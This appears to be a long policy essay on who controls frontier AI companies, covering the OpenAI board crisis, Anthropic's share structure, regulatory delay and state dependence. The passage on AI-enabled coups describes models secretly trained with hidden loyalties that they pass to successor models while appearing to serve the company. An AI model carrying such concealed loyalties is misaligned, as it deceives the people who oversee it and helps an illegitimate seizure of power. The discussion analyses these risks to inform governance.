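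Dual-class shares are becoming more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed their shares in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors who earn such returns have little reason to insist on the power to remove a founder.

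### Hassabis and his superiors

Hassabis is easier to overrule than Zuckerberg or Musk. He runs Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet, and answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace that board because their ten-vote shares together give them just over half the votes. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. Nothing in Alphabet's legal form protects DeepMind's stated mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

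When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

He may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted a decision he could not stop. A head of DeepMind who still held the founders' 2014 view could have objected or resigned, but could not have kept the pledge in force without Pichai's agreement. Alphabet meets the replaceability condition for its AI leader, but this makes Pichai's, Page's and Brin's values matter more.

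### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Microsoft and the subsidiary's other investors could not elect any directors, and Altman owned no shares in the subsidiary, so on paper few chief executives were easier to remove. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

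After Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal looked doubtful without Altman. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

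OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without him. Similarly, the early Interstate Commerce Commission could issue orders but could not make railroads obey them. A board's formal power to dismiss a leader has little effect if the staff and investors will follow that leader.

Altman's return does not prove that every attempt to remove a leader would fail. The directors explained themselves badly, and employees who knew of no serious misconduct had little reason to support them. The dispute was not a clean test of whether a board can restrain a reckless leader, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than safety concerns, had prompted the decision. Altman also made some concessions, accepting the review and staying off the board until it ended in March 2024.

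### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director.

OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The agreement gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because employees who might leave to follow a leader are less likely to resign over a month's delay to a product.

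Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, he makes that decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The committee does not have to approve each launch, so the decision stands unless the committee learns of a problem and chooses to act.

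The committee's independence is also uncertain, because many of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board as well. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two roles, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Aprill thought the arrangement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants, but said that outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works because OpenAI has to publish so little.

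### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has the most complicated structure. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes how control is divided among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
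| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share with no claim on profits. The Class F share separates control from wealth more completely than ten-vote shares do. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. At that ratio, each co-founder owns roughly 1.4% of the company, and all seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them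 with about 2% of the company in total, but they would still have 50.1% of the vote. A founder in Zuckerberg's position who gave away 80% of his shares would keep about 22% of the votes, because ten-vote shares normally become ordinary ones when they change hands.

But a majority of the seven co-founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need at least two others to agree with them. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace all the directors at once.

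The trust could bring about Amodei's dismissal because it chooses a majority of the directors. It is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, but in October it had four, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. The trustees cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

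That influence also depends on the trustees filling the seats they control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie, so the vacancy gave Amodei the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed.

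Madison's point about appointments also applies here. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If the gamble succeeds, trustees acting on their own values can restrain Amodei. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. Such a body might catch a leader who misuses company money but still defer to him on whether a model is dangerous.

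### Can shareholders overrule the trust?

A check on the leader is weak if the leader's allies can abolish it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, before the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers called this last route a failsafe against the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

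AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength, because Anthropic had not published the details. The company's charter offers the trust some protection. In it, loops found that turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so any way of overruling the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

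Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it or stay neutral. At OpenAI, employees forced the outcome of the dispute by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a similar dispute through their special shares. If they proved as loyal to Amodei as OpenAI's employees were to Altman, the trustees could lose much as OpenAI's directors did.

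The prospectus is less clear about who makes the decisions in which leaders' values matter most. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer made that decision and then informed the board and the trust.

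### Founder control as protection for a mission

Anthropic defends the founders' vote as a way to protect its public purpose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the prospectus describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This defense has some merit. Anthropic gave up revenue when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. If investors had controlled the board, they might have replaced the directors who allowed this. The public could not have sued, because in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

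But if this defence is right, leaders' values still matter. Founders can protect a mission from investors only if they care about it, and they may stop caring. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had dropped that status by May 2024.

Separate guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees, are meant to solve this problem, but they have a poor record. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on for-profit companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever done so. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement put an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism.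 Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but at both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the guardians' legal rights did not guarantee that they would prevail.

Lévesque doubts that any of these structures makes much difference. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal forms, but they all need enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque argues that all three companies put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

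Lévesque means this as a criticism, but it would also support Barnett. If investors' demands decide every hard case, the leaders' values have little effect, no matter who has the votes. "All" is too strong, though, since Anthropic withheld Mythos for about two months. Anthropic also doesn't urgently need new investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

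However, Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It will need far higher sales to pay for that, so a leader who wanted to stop selling a profitable model in a few years might not be able to afford to. The founders created this pressure themselves by signing the contracts, and it works whether or not shareholders can dismiss them.

### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

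If nobody can overrule a leader, the company's results should depend more on that person's judgement, good or bad. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this on 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999, excluding financial firms and utilities. They used three signs of a chief executive's power: having founded the firm, being the only manager on its board, and combining the top titles, such as chairman and president.

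The study compared each firm's monthly share return with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. The average gap, in either direction, was 6.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the firm's size, age, debt, industry and other factors, the gap was about 1.2 points larger under a founder, an increase of nearly a fifth, and 0.3 points larger when the chief executive was the only manager on the board. Combining the titles made no statistically significant difference.

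Power was associated with more extreme results, both good and bad, but founders' firms were more profitable on average and had higher market values relative to their assets. This comparison may overstate how well founders do, because Adams and colleagues studied companies that were in the Fortune 500 in 1998, which left out any founder who had already ruined a firm.

Founders may also be more likely to stay in charge of companies whose business is volatile to begin with, so the correlation alone does not prove that power causes extreme results. Adams and colleagues tested for this possibility further and concluded that the evidence was consistent with power being the cause.

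Their explanation applies to values as well as to judgement. When several executives share a decision, they have to compromise, so each person's opinion has less effect. The three possible leaders described earlier would test a model for 10, 60 or 120 days. If the leader decides alone, replacing the least cautious with the most cautious adds 110 days of testing. If the leader is one of three executives who settle on the average of their preferences, the same replacement adds only about 37 days.

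Zuckerberg and Musk can decide almost alone. Anthropic's seven co-founders seem to have more need to compromise, but they left OpenAI and started a company together, so they probably share many views. If they do, their compromises would be close to what any one of them would have chosen alone.

### Staff as a check

Employees can restrain a leader even where directors cannot, because the best researchers are scarce. Brookings quotes an AI technologist who estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown.

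Google's employees once got the company to give up a military contract. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In April 2024 some employees held sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. The first protest was much larger, which probably helps explain why it succeeded.

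Employees' power has other limits. Brookings notes that no single employee may be able to stop a release, that leaders control the budgets for training, and that companies can replace people who resign. Employees also don't always want to restrain their leader. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their CEO.

A few dissenters are much weaker than 700 colleagues acting together. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

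The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company needs some rules about confidential information, and employees can break them with good intentions. But in either case, the dismissals could weaken the staff's power. Colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may avoid legitimate conversations with outside evaluators, and the board and the public would then learn less about what the company is doing.

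### If AI does the work

Employees can restrain a leader only while the leader needs them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end that need. Even dictators have relied on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to carry out orders. A leader with AI systems capable of the same work could do without them. Inside an AI company, the leader might direct a large workforce of AI researchers that would never sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

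Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. A leader, or a few engineers, might train a model to serve them while appearing to serve the company. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The remaining employees might keep approving the models' work without knowing whose interests it served.

Companies are deliberately relying more on AI labour. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Staff would probably lose bargaining power well before AI replaced all of them. A company that needed 50 researchers instead of 500 would depend more on each of them, but its leader could choose 50 who were unlikely to object.

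AI systems doing a company's work might refuse improper orders. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always required, and to refuse to take part. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to following instructions through its chain of command, but it also rules out some harmful uses no matter who asks for them. If these rules work as intended, a leader who replaced human employees with AI would still face some resistance.

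But the leader has authority over the training that produces this resistance, and a company can retrain a model that refuses too much, which no chief executive can do to an employee. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies audit their models for hidden loyalties and give no single person exclusive access to the most capable systems.

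## Whether rules arrive in time

Rules can stop a leader's values from mattering only if they take effect before the leader makes irreversible choices. For example, a leader who wanted an AI model to be secretly loyal to them would be unlikely to volunteer for an audit. Someone else would have to require the audit before the leader trained the model, because a year later the model might already be helping to build its successors.

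### How long earlier industries waited

Regulatory delay is the time between the start of an industry and the rules that constrain it. The table shows, for four American industries, the number of years until the first national law and the number until national authority clearly changed what companies did.

| Industry | Start | First national law | First effective national rule |
|---|---|---|---|
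| Railroads | 1830 | 1887 (57 years) | 1906 (76 years) |
| Oil | 1859 | 1890 (31 years) | 1911 (52 years) |
| Electric power | 1882 | 1920 (38 years) | 1935 (53 years) |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920 | 1912 (before it began) | 1927 (7 years) |

Some of these dates are debatable. Congress did not write the Sherman Act specifically for oil, and the 1920 power law covered only the licensing of dams. State commissions had been setting electricity prices since 1907. Still, in all four industries, 15 to 21 years passed between the first national law and the first effective rule.

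The wait for rules was shortest in broadcasting. A 1912 law required radio stations to have licences but did not let the government refuse one. After a court confirmed this in 1926, stations moved onto one another's frequencies, and broadcasters themselves wanted Congress to step in.

By these standards, legislators have been quick with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and California passed a law on frontier models less than three years later. But AI may change much more in three years than railroads did.

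### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has its own problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

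When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would have acted sooner but missed the models that now worry people most.

Delay can also make a rule more expensive for a company. A rule that sharply cut Anthropic's sales would now threaten its ability to pay for the computing power it has committed to buying. The same rule would have cost the company much less in 2022.

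Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. This is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know. Disclosure gives regulators the information they lack, and legislators can easily repeal the requirement if it proves useless. However, disclosure leaves company leaders free to decide in the meantime.

### Converting delay into AI progress

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. METR's measurements of AI models can be used to roughly quantify this comparison.

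METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

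Suppose that Congress needs two years to turn a proposal into a law in force. That is 24/3.6, or about 6.7, doublings, and

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

so if the best model could do one-hour tasks when a legislator introduced the bill, the best model when the law took effect could do 100-hour tasks.

The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, which would give only an 11-fold to 16-fold increase over two years. Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people probably matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those figures, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put the two-year increase between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

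Even if the arithmetic is right, a hundredfold longer time horizon does not make a model a hundred times as capable or as dangerous. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work companies can automate, and that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Individual estimates are also very imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

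Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI capabilities look much less dramatic in work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work has less clear goals than a benchmark and requires more knowledge of the surrounding project.

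If Naam is right, legislators have more time to deal with the replacement of office workers than METR's trend suggests, but they may not have much more to deal with hacking. Breaking into a network is a fairly well-defined task, and an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

The two-year figure is a guess. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. If Cohen is right and Congress can't override the veto, a federal law would have to wait for a new president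 in January 2029, which is slightly more than two years away, or about seven doublings at METR's current rate.

### What the current laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The law therefore limits what a leader can hide and makes it illegal to break a published safety promise. But the leader still chooses what to promise, and the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version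 and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue averaged about that much every 12 minutes over the first nine months of 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028. The audits will make it harder for a leader to publish a good framework and then ignore it, but they don't start for more than a year.

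These laws would do little to narrow the gap between the three hypothetical leaders, who would test a model for 10, 60 or 120 days. Each could write a framework that fits their own testing period, and the public would learn how long each one tested. That publicity might still shame the least cautious leader into testing for longer, and customers, investors and courts could hold the company to what it had disclosed.

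California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought the technology was "still in its infancy". He was in effect citing the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that regulators know too little about a technology while it is new.

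California is also still deciding how to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the choices the state faces a year after the law passed. Congress could also override state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do this for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

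**The EU AI Act** regulates more of a leader's decisions. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

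Under the EU's AI Act, a leader who released a model in Europe without any safety testing would be breaking the law. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so leaders still have considerable discretion over how much is acceptable. The Act doesn't cover military uses, and it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Those rules matter less here because they mostly concern particular applications, not the decisions of frontier companies' leaders.

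### Older laws and faster orders

Fraud, negligence and product liability law existed before AI and apply to AI companies without any new statute. The Character.AI case took about 15 months from the mother's complaint to the settlement, far less than any of the delays for railroads or oil. Companies can also respond before they lose a case, since a leader who expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

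Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. If another six months of testing would cost it $5 billion, a leader who cares only about the company will release the model, and one who cares about everyone else will wait. The leader's values decide whether the model is released, even though liability law is in force from the first day.

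Governments can also act without waiting for a new law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, because of fears about hacking. An official can issue an order in days, which keeps up with AI development much better than the two years in the METR calculation.

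These interventions are the best evidence that an institution can overrule an AI leader in time. But Axios calls them improvised, and the administration could reverse its decisions as quickly as it made them. Without settled criteria, the result depends heavily on what the officials in charge value. Those officials also have to know about the danger, which is harder when a company uses a model only internally.

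### Slowing development instead

If law cannot move faster, AI could move more slowly. Amodei called for this in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November he set out what a law might contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed five elements:

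- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, a step that a White House accord had also encouraged.
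- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Companies might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This plan covers choices that the state laws do not, especially about training and internal use. Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chips and data centres so that Chinese companies do not catch up while American ones wait.

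A rough estimate of the waiting period's effect assumes that each doubling of the time horizon requires one new model and that the wait adds its full length to every doubling. On these assumptions, a 60-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 5.6, and a 90-day wait to about 6.6. Over two years, the horizon would then grow between 13-fold and 20-fold instead of a hundredfold. That is close to the largest slowdown the rule could produce, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, and more computing power would still improve the new ones.

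Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. On the same assumptions, that would reduce the two-year increase only to about 60-fold, and only at Anthropic. According to Stanton, the company has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Another chief executive could have decided against either measure, or could drop them next month. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public.

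Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has so far found little support outside Anthropic.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

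One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. The score takes little computation, and a company can calculate it before anyone knows what else a model can do, which makes it attractive when regulators are short of time.

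But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to use more of it. A company could then make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction, and so without reaching the limit.

This seems a strong enough reason not to use perplexity alone. Combining it with tests of specific dangers would be harder to game, but those tests take time to design, and companies would have to agree on them.

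In July 2026, before either leader's proposal, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools matter because a government cannot enforce a slowdown until it can tell whether companies are obeying. The letter also suggests that a leader who agreed to slow down would have support among the staff, though the signatories could not make that decision themselves.

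### A choice that nobody can take back

A delay in making rules does less damage when people can still undo what happened in the meantime. The Interstate Commerce Commission was about twenty years late for the merchants of Troy, Alabama. The merchants never recovered what they had overpaid, but the railroads could still lower their rates. The Supreme Court could still break up Standard Oil 41 years after the company was founded.

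A new rule can't undo the release of a model's weights. Suppose that in January 2027 a company publishes the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in hospital software. Within weeks, people have copied it onto thousands of computers, and some have retrained it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. If Congress banned such releases in January 2029, the ban would stop the company from publishing its next model, but nobody could collect the copies of this one. The European Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, but that wouldn't remove the copies either.

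The release is irreversible, but the harm might not last. Hospitals could use the same model to find and fix flaws in their software, and after two years better defences might make the model obsolete. A model that helped people make a dangerous virus would be worse, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program.

A leader's influence also depends on how far ahead the company is. If a competitor would have published an equally capable model a month later, the leader's decision to publish brings the danger forward by only a month. A company with a six-month lead has much more influence, because it can decide whether defenders get the model before attackers do. Anthropic gave defenders that head start with Mythos Preview. A leader who believed more strongly in open access might have published the weights on the first day, and none of the three state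 laws would have prevented it.

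## Governments that depend on the companies they regulate

The federal government might have stopped such a release with an emergency order, but only if officials had been willing to issue one. State dependence, meaning a government's need for something a firm supplies, can make officials reluctant to constrain or punish that firm. It can weaken the authority and independence conditions even if nobody takes a bribe.

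### Why officials listen to business

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic argument that governments in market economies depend on business. Businesspeople decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually can't order one to invest, so it has to make investing worthwhile. If companies invest less, people lose their jobs and officials lose elections. Officials therefore try to give business what it needs before any lobbyist asks. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In a 1982 essay, he compared the market to a prison because it punishes reform automatically, even if the executives who cut investment after a new tax are thinking only of their costs.

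David Vogel, another political scientist, objected that American business lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety in the 1960s and early 1970s. He argued that companies have the most influence when the public is worried about the economy. Lindblom's argument is also about business as a whole. A single firm gets much less protection if officials can buy the same thing elsewhere.

A government may depend on AI companies for military capability, expertise or economic growth. Military dependence can protect one company if its model is much better than its rivals'. If officials can't judge a model without its maker's help, the company can influence what they learn. Economic dependence mainly protects the industry as a whole, since a job or a dollar of tax revenue is worth the same whichever company it comes from.

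### The oil cartel case

In the early 1950s the US government was prosecuting the largest oil companies while also relying on them. Records later published by the State Department and a Senate subcommittee show the order of events:

- **1951:** Iran nationalised the oil fields of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a British firm. The other large companies stayed away from Iranian oil, and Iran's exports collapsed.
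- **June 1952:** President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of the international oil cartel. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission had accused seven companies, five of them American, of dividing up markets and fixing prices.
- **January 1953:** In his last days in office, Truman ended the criminal investigation and told the Justice Department to prepare a civil case instead.
- **April 1953:** Under President Eisenhower, the department sued the five American companies.
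- **August 1953:** The National Security Council directed that enforcing antitrust law against Western oil companies in the Near East could come second to national security. Later that month, a coup backed by American and British intelligence removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.
- **January 1954:** The attorney general advised that American companies could join a consortium to run Iran's oil industry without breaking antitrust law.
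- **Autumn 1954:** The consortium took over. The five companies that the government was suing each received 8% of it.

Truman backed away from the criminal case before the coup, so the consortium can't have been his only reason. The State, Defense and Interior departments had argued that the West needed the companies' oil and that a prosecution would damage American interests abroad. Leonard Emmerglick, a Justice Department lawyer on the case, later testified that Truman had relied on General Omar Bradley's assurance that national security required the change. But American officials were already discussing how the companies could help with Iran in late 1952. The companies had plenty of oil elsewhere, so they could insist on legal protection before they took part.

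The civil suit lasted until 1968. Three of the five companies settled and the government dropped its case against the other two, which left the companies' joint ventures in the Middle East intact. Three of the five were descendants of Standard Oil. The companies' usefulness abroad gave them more discretion, but all five used it in much the same way, so there is little sign that any one executive's values mattered.

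Truman treated the steel industry very differently. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. He needed both oil and steel, but the oil companies were still supplying oil, while a labour dispute was about to stop steel production. A government's dependence on companies seems to protect them until supply is in doubt, when the government may turn to coercion.

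### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By July 2025 the company had a Top Secret clearance and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or alter a model after delivering it.

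In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

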